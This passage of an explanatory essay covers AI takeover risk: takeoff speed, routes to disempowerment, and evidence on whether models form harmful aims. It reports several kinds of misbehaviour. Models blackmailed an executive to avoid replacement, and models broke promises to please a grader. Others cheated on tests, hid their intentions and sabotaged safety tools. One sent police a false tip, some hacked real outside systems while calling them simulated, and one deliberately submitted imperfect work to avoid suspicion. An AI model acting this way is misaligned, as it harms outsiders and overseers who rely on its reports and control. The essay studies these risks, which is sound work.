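| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in AI ability on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
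| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of the methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less than 4%. That low estimate shows how surprising the evidence was, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the model's new dates.

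*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred on some measures and slower progress on others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

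### How well AI does real research

OpenAI has also been measuring how much AI helps its researchers. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

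In its November figures, AI agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and they did well at checking training runs. But they failed 75% of complex tasks in writing the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such figures undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Naam estimates that, in real work, AI completes tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google 80% of the time. Extending METR's results to the best models gives a task length of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

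AI can complete nearly half of tasks lasting several hours but reaches 80% success only on tasks of a few minutes. One explanation for this gap is that many of these tasks are hard for reasons other than length. A ten-minute job may depend on something that only a colleague knows, and some jobs may be impossible for anyone, as Naam's critics have suggested. These critics also suggest that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies.

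Naam's figures are strong evidence that companies won't soon leave AI unsupervised on large projects. They are weaker evidence against faster AI research, because a laboratory can discard failed attempts and keep the good ones. This works only if somebody can tell the good attempts from the failures, so AI's weak results on judgment matter more than its failure rate. If AI remained poor at choosing research directions, people would still set the pace for that part of the work.

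Adoption outside the laboratory could be even slower, as the "normal technology" view predicts, but this would not delay a takeover that began inside an AI company.

### Fast takeoffs and slow disasters

Takeoff and onset can combine in four ways:

- **Fast takeoff, short onset.** One system becomes superintelligent within weeks and seizes control before anyone notices any harm.
- **Fast takeoff, long onset.** AI overtakes every human expert within a year, but laws and habit keep it out of most jobs. People then lose their influence over 30 years as one institution after another adopts it.
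- **Slow takeoff, short onset.** Over decades, countries give AI systems control of drones, weapons factories and surveillance. The systems follow their orders but misjudge one another's strength, and a crisis becomes an all-out war within hours.
- **Slow takeoff, long onset.** AI improves steadily and spreads through society while pursuing crude measures of success, as in the first part of *What failure looks like*.

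Fast takeoff with a long onset is the least plausible combination. AI that surpassed every expert could help companies adopt it faster, and if it sought power, it would have little reason to wait 30 years. A fast takeoff therefore makes a short onset more likely but does not guarantee one. A slow takeoff could still end in sudden disaster, because automated weapons need only be fast and widely used to cause one.

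### How a small lead could become decisive

A gradual takeoff could also end abruptly if one project pulled far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, as in Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff* story.

The argument depends on how much power a lead gives. A carmaker whose designs are a year ahead of its competitors' can't overpower them. But if research moved ten times as fast, a year's lead could equal ten years of progress at the old speed. A country with weapons ten years more advanced than its enemies' might win a war quickly.

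AI that speeds up the leader's research could speed up its rivals' research too, but whether this protects them depends on how they get the AI. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead when it develops AI that makes research ten times faster. If its rivals can buy or copy that AI immediately, they can reach the leader's current position in about five weeks, and the leader will still be only 12 months ahead, measured at the old pace of research. If the rivals have to develop the AI themselves, they need another year, during which the leader does ten years' worth of research at the old pace.

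There is some evidence for each case. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than they release and run them with far more computing power than the public can. This helps the leader keep its advantage. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Theft would shrink the lead, although it could make the leader more willing to use its advantage before losing it.

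Nobody knows how large a lead an AI project would need to win against everyone else. Comparing resources suggests that it would need a substantial share of the world's computing power, wealth or weapons, because everyone else would oppose it. History suggests that it could start with less, since Hitler controlled almost nothing in 1920 and ruled much of Europe 20 years later. But he rose by persuading people and taking over an existing state, and a coalition then defeated him. An AI project might gain power in the same way and still be unable to defeat everyone else.

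A sudden seizure of power is therefore possible even in a gradual takeoff. The argument doesn't show that one is likely, because the project would have to keep its methods secret, turn better research into usable weapons and factories, and act before its rivals caught up.

### Whether people could fix AI as they go

A long onset gives people time to correct mistakes, but that helps only if the corrections work. After comparing the seven takeover stories in 2021, the same two researchers considered what would happen if people fixed each fault in AI as it appeared.

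If such fixes always worked, people could keep making them until they had safe AI. If they never worked, accidents would continue and might frighten people into stopping. The researchers thought the most dangerous possibility was that fixes would work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones.

For example, suppose a city uses AI to approve building plans, and the AI learns to pass unsafe designs that look tidy. The city hires engineers to check its decisions, and the buildings improve, so the city lets the AI approve bridges and power stations as well. Eventually the designs become too complicated for the engineers to understand, but by then the city has no other way to assess them. The engineers' early success makes the later failure more dangerous because it gives people a reason to trust the AI.

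The researchers thought that existing training methods probably led to this middle case, because they reward AI for results that look good to people. Better ways to check AI's work could change that, and the argument is weaker for systems whose results people can test directly.

Faster progress also leaves less time for each correction. Suppose developers need nine months to notice a fault, find its cause and change the training. If they release a new generation of AI every 12 months, they can repair the fault before the next one arrives. If AI research doubles in speed, the next generation arrives after six months with the same fault. AI could help with the repair too, but some harms take time to appear, however quickly anyone can analyse them, as when a bridge cracks only after five winters.

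A quick takeover would leave no time for this kind of repair, however well it usually worked. The slower routes lead to catastrophe only if people keep using AI despite the problems they see.

### Why people might ignore warning shots

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, expects unusually strong public support for preventing an unusually harmful technology. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging example, since after 1945 the countries that had them did not use them in every war where they might have gained an advantage. Carlsmith points to climate change as a discouraging example, because the problem has continued to grow even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments began to pay serious attention in the late 1960s.

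Which example AI resembles depends on whom an accident harms, and how soon. If a bank's AI loses the bank's own money overnight, the bank will probably switch it off. If the AI makes the bank richer for ten years by selling loans that later ruin its customers, the bank has much less reason to act, and it can use its profits to lobby against new rules.

Scenarios with large, obvious disasters require the strongest pressure to keep using AI. The pressure can be weaker if most of what people measure is improving, as in the first part of *What failure looks like*, because people may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. It can also be weaker in *Another alignment failure story*, where people respond to accidents and work hard on repairs, but the repairs stop working.

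Companies can prepare for this by deciding in advance which signs would make them act. Anthropic has set thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research, but people have already had trouble telling when the company has crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet a further threshold, for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met this further threshold.

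A threshold of this kind could give earlier warning than an accident would. It would help only if the company knew when it had crossed the threshold and had committed to a costly response.

### What would appear first

The routes would probably produce different early signs:

| Route | Likely first signs |
|---|---|
| Quick intended takeover | Research speeds up inside one company, and its private models pull ahead of public ones. There may be no sign outside. |
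| Patient intended takeover | AI systems commit small frauds or resist shutdown, then seem to behave better as people punish the failures they catch. |
| Gradual disempowerment | Profits and output rise while wages lose their share of income. Officials approve more decisions that they can't assess. |
| Collapse from accumulated damage | Failures spread further and repairs take longer, especially where many organisations rely on the same model. |
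| Automated war | Armies give AI more authority to respond to attacks, and leaders have less time to intervene. |

A longer time horizon would not distinguish between these routes, because more capable AI could contribute to any of them. Rapid growth in the use of AI would not distinguish between them either, because it could lead to dependence or simply make people better off. Even with proof that AI had automated AI research, observers could infer little about onset unless they also knew how secret the results were and how much of the world relied on AI.

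A fall in the number of accidents would be especially hard to interpret, because developers might have fixed only the failures they could detect. To find out whether this had happened, investigators would need to search for faults that the developers' own checks could have missed.

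## Whether AI systems form harmful aims and act on them

An intended takeover requires AI that pursues an aim its developers didn't want and keeps pursuing it when people get in the way. AI models have already lied, cheated and broken into other companies' computers, but this behavior has several possible explanations. A model may have a hidden aim of its own. It may do whatever it expects to earn a high score, because training rewarded that. Or it may be erratic and would act differently if it met the same situation again.

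The explanation affects which catastrophe to expect. Systems with a shared hidden aim could wait for a chance to take power, as in the second part of *What failure looks like*. Systems that chase scores could seize the sensors that measure their work, as in *Another alignment failure story*. Erratic systems would be more likely to cause accidents, and these would get worse as people gave the systems more important jobs.

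### Blackmail at an invented company

In the best-known experiments on harmful aims, run in 2025, Anthropic gave AI models jobs at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to the company's email discovered that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 follow-up that leading models had also taken harmful actions in scenarios involving corporate espionage and murder.

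The model may simply have been continuing the story it was given when it resorted to blackmail, although the blackmail also looks like evidence of a coherent aim because it protected the model from replacement. The secret and the threat turned up together in the model's email, as they might in a thriller, which made blackmail an obvious next step. Anthropic later reached a similar view. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way.

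A model that imitates a villain while running a real company's email could still do damage. Results for newer models are also hard to interpret. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from October 2025, because the model often wrote that the scenarios looked like tests.

The follow-up describes less theatrical cases, in which models worked against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker. In some of them, models altered records or hid a code change. These cases are closer to ordinary office work, so the behaviour is harder to dismiss as role-play. But they are individual cases and don't show how common the behaviour is.

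### Whether models side with their grader

Companies now train models heavily by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to help users will behave the same as one that aims for a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

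Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run that targeted only capability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool on a coding job that required it.

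| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well. In one run, the late version recalled that leadership treated any lie as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would fail unfinished work, and made the promise while planning to break it.

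The same shift appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the researchers set these other authorities against one another, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training. This suggests the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others.

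This is the best evidence for reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. It also doesn't show why the model sought reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a *terminal* reward-seeker, which values approval as an end, from an *instrumental* one, which seeks approval to protect some other aim. The instrumental kind is the patient influence-seeker of Christiano's theory. Both kinds would break the promise, and they would behave differently only once the grader could no longer affect them.

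Cheating is common in tests too. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of standard tasks, and some leading models cheated in most cases, according to NIST, the American standards agency. More capable models generally cheated more. Cheating could come from reward-seeking or from a narrower habit of making tests pass, but training a model to cheat does seem to have wider effects. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research's training had taught to cheat on coding tasks. On one question of style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

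In a result from November 2025, an experimental Anthropic model that had learned to cheat began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. If the same thing happens in ordinary training, a habit of chasing scores could develop into something closer to a hostile aim.

### How an unrewarded trait can spread

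Training can make a trait more common even if the grader doesn't reward it directly. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite and the rest are blunt, and that 60% of the polite answers are correct but only 40% of the blunt ones. If training keeps the correct answers, 60% of those it keeps will be polite, although the grader checked only for correctness.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a very simple artificial system, that training can spread a trait it doesn't reward. Reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The trait couldn't spread if no action displayed it at the start. By this reasoning, influence-seeking could spread through training without anyone rewarding it, but only if some attempts already showed it and those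 attempts tended to score well.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) mathematically models how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a company can run 1,000 training attempts. If it uses them all on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward up to 1,000 times. If it runs ten attempts on each of 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn reward at most ten times. Working out what the grader scores highly could still earn reward in all 1,000 attempts.

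Doing what the user wants would also score well on every task if the graders always rewarded it. But wherever a grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeker scores higher. Varied training is therefore safer if the graders are good, but companies can't count on having good graders for every task. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues had no narrower training run for comparison.

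### Errors that follow no aim

A model that fails because it pursues the wrong aim should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to measure how much of AI models' error is systematic. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

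For example, a model attempts two programming tasks ten times each, scoring 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. It fails the first task every time, so its average score is 0. It fails the second task twice, so its average score is 0.8, its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

| Task | Failures in ten attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
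| First | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Total | 12 | 1.04 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

Error-incoherence is 0.16 ÷ 1.2, or about 13%, so most of the error is systematic. If the model then learned to pass the first task every time, the total error would fall to 0.2, but error-incoherence would rise to 80%, meaning that most of the remaining error would be inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and China's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more inconsistent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial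 accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This favours inconsistent error, but the tasks limit how much it shows about aims. Most had a clear right answer, and a wrong answer to a chemistry question usually serves no aim. Hägele and colleagues add that the tasks rewarded what their designers intended. They worry that systematic error will dominate as models improve if the training goal is wrong. The o3 experiment created a conflict of this kind, and the late version broke promises very consistently.

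The measure can also make a rare but deliberate act look random. With pass-or-fail scoring, a model that fails a test once in 100 attempts has an error-incoherence of 99%, whatever caused the failure. If a model had a hidden aim but acted on it only in the few runs where it concluded nobody was watching, most of its error would count as variance.

### A false tip to the police

Some of the evidence comes from incidents that nobody staged. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data or got around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

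Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

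Under Ward and colleagues' test, a model intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the model had that outcome been certain anyway. Suppose completing the example task was worth 1 to Haiku and leaving the form blank was worth 0. If the task was certain to get done some other way, leaving the form blank would also be worth 1. If something else was certain to mislead the police, leaving the form blank would still be worth 0, because the task would be unfinished. On these assumptions, Haiku intended to complete the task and misled the police as a side effect.

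The assumption about what Haiku valued is a reasonable guess given its assignment. Researchers could check it by giving the model many other pages with forms. If it also invented restaurant bookings and airline complaints, it was probably just filling in forms, but if it invented information only for the police, researchers would need to explain why.

### Harm for the sake of a task

The more serious incidents happened during tests of hacking skill. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, in which four Claude models had entered real outside systems. The instructions for each exercise said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it on.

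In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve hidden text from a fictional company. It published malicious software in a public code library, 15 outside systems installed the software, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

In July, Anthropic mostly accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had changed its mind. It showed the same computer outputs one at a time to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

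Anthropic also restarted the model partway through the record with altered evidence. At one restart point, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. When a line of output stated that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original method of publishing the software, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

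Harm to outsiders may be best described as a risk the model would take to finish its task, at least until it could no longer explain away the evidence that the target was real. The harm would probably fail the test of direct intent, because it did nothing to advance the exercise. It doesn't look like a pure accident either, because the model often carried on after writing that the target might be real.

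The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. If the model had a lasting aim of harming outsiders, a one-sentence reminder presumably would not have stopped it so often. But the result also gives some support to MIRI's concern about persistence, since a few steps of the model's own activity often outweighed the reminder.

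In the four incidents, Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. But Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm if the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% against 13%). Højmark and colleagues also cite a case of real concealment, in which the earlier Claude Mythos Preview obtained a test's answers without permission and deliberately submitted imperfect work to avoid suspicion. It apparently did this to do well on the test.

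These behaviours don't seem to be confined to one faulty set-up. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, internet access was deliberately enabled. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In a simulated version of the software incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

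### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected an evaluation, an effect the company called "moderate". Anthropic didn't think this prevented it from finding important problems.

Suspicion of being tested has since become very common. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a similar model behaved perfectly in 100 runs but raised that possibility in 96 of them, only four runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't mention a test. A model that misbehaved in half of such runs would still have a one-in-16 chance of behaving well in all four.

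Even those four runs might be misleading, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

Improved test results are hard to interpret if a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that in tests with a deliberately weakened barrier around the model, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the barrier in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2's output also expressed suspicion of a test more often than that of other recent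 Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The fall from 39% is large enough that some of it is probably real improvement, but the test can't show how much.

A model that suspects its situation is simulated can also behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. In Anthropic's re-creation of that incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that thinks it is playing a hacking game may do things it would refuse to do to a real company, so a test that looks artificial could understate or overstate the danger.

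Models' suspicion that they are being tested interferes even with tests of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues set up a conflict between users and graders, but some models recognised it as a test and sided with users because they expected that to earn the reward. Seeking reward could therefore lead a model to act as if it were uninterested in reward.

### Early takeovers or products of training

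Some people will see these incidents as early forms of an intended takeover. Models have worked around obstacles for many hours, explained away evidence that should have stopped them, and sometimes concealed what they did. On this reading, a more capable model with a longer-term goal could do the same on a far larger scale. It wouldn't need to start with a hidden plan, just as Bostrom's AI whose goal was to make its sponsor happy didn't.

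The other reading is that prompts and training produced these behaviours, and that they don't amount to a lasting aim. The blackmail depended on a suggestive scenario, the promise-breaking changed with the model's beliefs about the grader, and a fresh reminder usually stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) found no dangerous coherent misaligned goals in its models, only limited misalignment in particular contexts. Later incidents were worse than any Anthropic had reported before, but the models involved were still trying to complete their assigned exercises.

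The second reading fits the present evidence better, because nobody has found a deployed model pursuing the same harmful aim across unrelated tasks. But that reading is only limited reassurance about later systems. A system that will do great damage to finish an assigned task could be dangerous without any lasting aim of its own, and training that rewards results may be making models more persistent.

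Researchers could distinguish between the readings by testing whether a model pursues the same unassigned aim in unrelated settings, even when that lowers its score. For example, they could give copies of a model jobs in bookkeeping, translation and chip design, each with an opportunity to gain extra computer access that the job doesn't require. They could also lead the model to believe that nobody will grade or retrain it again.

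| Observation | Lasting hidden aim | Reward-seeking | Inconsistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded access is available in unrelated jobs | The model takes it in many of them, even at a cost to its score | The model takes it where it expects that to raise its score | The model takes it occasionally and rarely makes use of it |
| The model believes that grading has ended for good | It turns to the same aim in different jobs | It loses its reason to please a grader, so its behaviour is hard to predict | Little changes |
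| Researchers repeat the same situation many times | Its choices serve the same aim | Its choices follow what it thinks the grader wants | Its choices vary without a pattern |

A scheming model that was willing to wait might refuse the extra access because it suspected a trap, so the experiment could reveal a lasting aim but not rule one out. Implanting false beliefs in the model might help, as it did with o3, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on models that can recognise what researchers have done to them.

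Investigators can also look for a common aim across real incidents, where no researcher designed the situation. This will probably become harder, because a more capable model's suspicious actions will have more plausible explanations, as *How to design environments for understanding model motives* points out. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no further incident as serious as the four. But it searched for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed a model that pursued a hidden aim entirely within the company's own systems.

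## Whether people could lose control to AI that does what it is told

If researchers learned to build AI that had no aims of its own and did whatever its operators wanted, an AI takeover would be very unlikely unless somebody ordered one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control anyway, because companies and governments would no longer need them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

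Leaving most work to AI wouldn't be enough for people to lose control permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Proponents of the gradual view therefore have to explain why people with obedient AI couldn't tell it to restore their influence.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the report on takeoff speeds, doubts that people could lose control to AI that does what it is told. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from August 2025, he argues that the convincing versions of the gradual view either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He can imagine everyone losing power to aligned AI, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

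### Who would own the machines

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. But somebody has to own the AI companies, the robots and the land, and by default the owners will be people. If AI systems earn no wages either, all the economy's income goes to those owners.

If AI systems earn wages, competition should hold their pay down to the cost of running them. An AI that earns $10 an hour and pays $9 for computing power can save $1. But anyone can start more copies, and once enough copies push pay down to $9, none can save anything. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

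Kulveit answered that ownership is less secure than it looks, because it is hard to invest in everything that will matter in a very fast-changing economy. He also said that property rights hold only because states enforce them, so people who live off property depend more heavily on the state. One of his co-authors added that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The co-author also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Another reader replied that such rules keep out AI systems at least as much as people, so they would make some people richer than others without giving AI an advantage.

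Davidson has the stronger argument in this exchange about whether AI would end up owning everything, because nobody explained how obedient AI would come to hold property against its owners' wishes. Kulveit's warning is more serious for people who own little. If the economy and share prices both grew tenfold, a family with $200,000 in shares would have $2 million, while a family that had lived on wages would have only what the government gave it.

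David Duvenaud, another co-author, conceded in an interview with Rob Wiblin that this is one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story. He imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, nominally owned by a few people who produce nothing and make none of its decisions. An acre that housed 10 to 100 people might instead support millions of artificial minds, and others might come to think those people were selfish for keeping it.

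Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks supporting people would be cheap. Feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output. When a reader objected that maintaining today's living standards would cost roughly all of today's output, Greenblatt said his argument was only about keeping people alive. But if the economy grew a hundredfold, even those standards would cost only about 1% of output. People would be in danger mainly if whoever controlled the resources refused to pay.

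### Whose tastes would shape culture

AI may come to produce most of what people read and watch, but Davidson expects people to keep deciding what succeeds, because they will have the money. If some AI-made entertainment is bad for its audience, others will see them doing badly and copy people who are flourishing instead.

Kulveit objected that culture largely shapes people's tastes, and that wealth doesn't protect anyone from it. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate on American social media. He thinks they affect even what Elon Musk believes, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson replied that Musk has remained exceptionally productive and that people would own the AI systems producing culture. But owners may not care what their products do to the audience. One of Kulveit's co-authors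 pointed out that people already publish clickbait because it pays.

A reader compared AI's influence to that of Voltaire. The French court read him even though he attacked its privileges, because few royalist writers were as witty. AI could make wit plentiful, so even if groups favouring human control paid for 1% of AI writing and groups favouring AI rule paid for 99%, both might produce equally engaging work, and readers could choose the message they preferred.

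Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive when it argues openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Covert persuasion was much weaker in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). A chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

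These results suggest that secret manipulation is less effective than many people fear, at least over a few weeks and on one policy. They don't show what happens when someone consults the same AI about everything for ten years, or when rival systems argue on both sides.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for harmful reliance, meaning cases in which the AI might lead users to form a false picture of reality, adopt values that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which gives companies a reason to sell AI that encourages reliance.

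The study measured the potential for harm within conversations and didn't track what happened to users afterward. It also treats ordinary deference as harmless in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors and mechanics. According to the study, gradual disempowerment would be more permanent and pervasive than anything it measured. The results are a reason to watch how people use AI, but weak evidence that society is losing control.

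### Whether leaders could become figureheads

Even if most people lost their influence, Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China or the heads of AI companies would lose theirs. They could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen to them, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it.

Kulveit thinks people can formally hold power that they can no longer use. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money, but today's king has neither power in practice. Kulveit thinks large organisations already control the people nominally in charge of them, and that an organisation's AI will also serve the organisation rather than those people.

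Six months before Davidson's notes, he had argued in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that the most capable AI will probably come from a powerful company or a government, and that the process that produces it will determine whose wishes it follows. People who expect aligned AI to protect them tend instead to imagine a faithful assistant running in their own garage.

One reader pointed out that the example of the monarchy has a weakness, because English kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it. After defying Parliament, Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who refused. The history therefore looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. And if AI were obedient, the violence would have to come from other people, who would then hold the power themselves.

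Kulveit also argued that if the US government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever it recommends, while if it serves the president personally, the country is on its way to becoming a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials who saw themselves losing power wouldn't change the AI's goals. A government could also give courts and legislators authority over its AI, as it does over human officials. The dilemma is less strict than Kulveit suggests, but he is right that calling an AI "aligned" means little until someone specifies whose orders it follows.

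### Whether competition would force people out

One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined two groups of people, each with its own AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B tells its AI to do the same while making certain that the group's people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will be group A, and its people will no longer be in charge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that states that don't build AI to accumulate power will probably lose influence to those that do, which could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

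Greenblatt questioned whether group B would lose much by staying in charge. An aligned AI could compete as hard as group A's while leaving people the final say over how to use what it gained. He thinks shareholders and officials would insist on this just to keep their own power, without having to coordinate with anyone.

Group B is in a worse position if nobody has solved alignment. In Greenblatt's example, B may be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, so it has a 50% chance of finishing first. If B spends a month on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B has a one-in-six chance of winning with AI that it controls. But Greenblatt would call the other outcomes failures of alignment, and he expects B to lose time to safety work only once.

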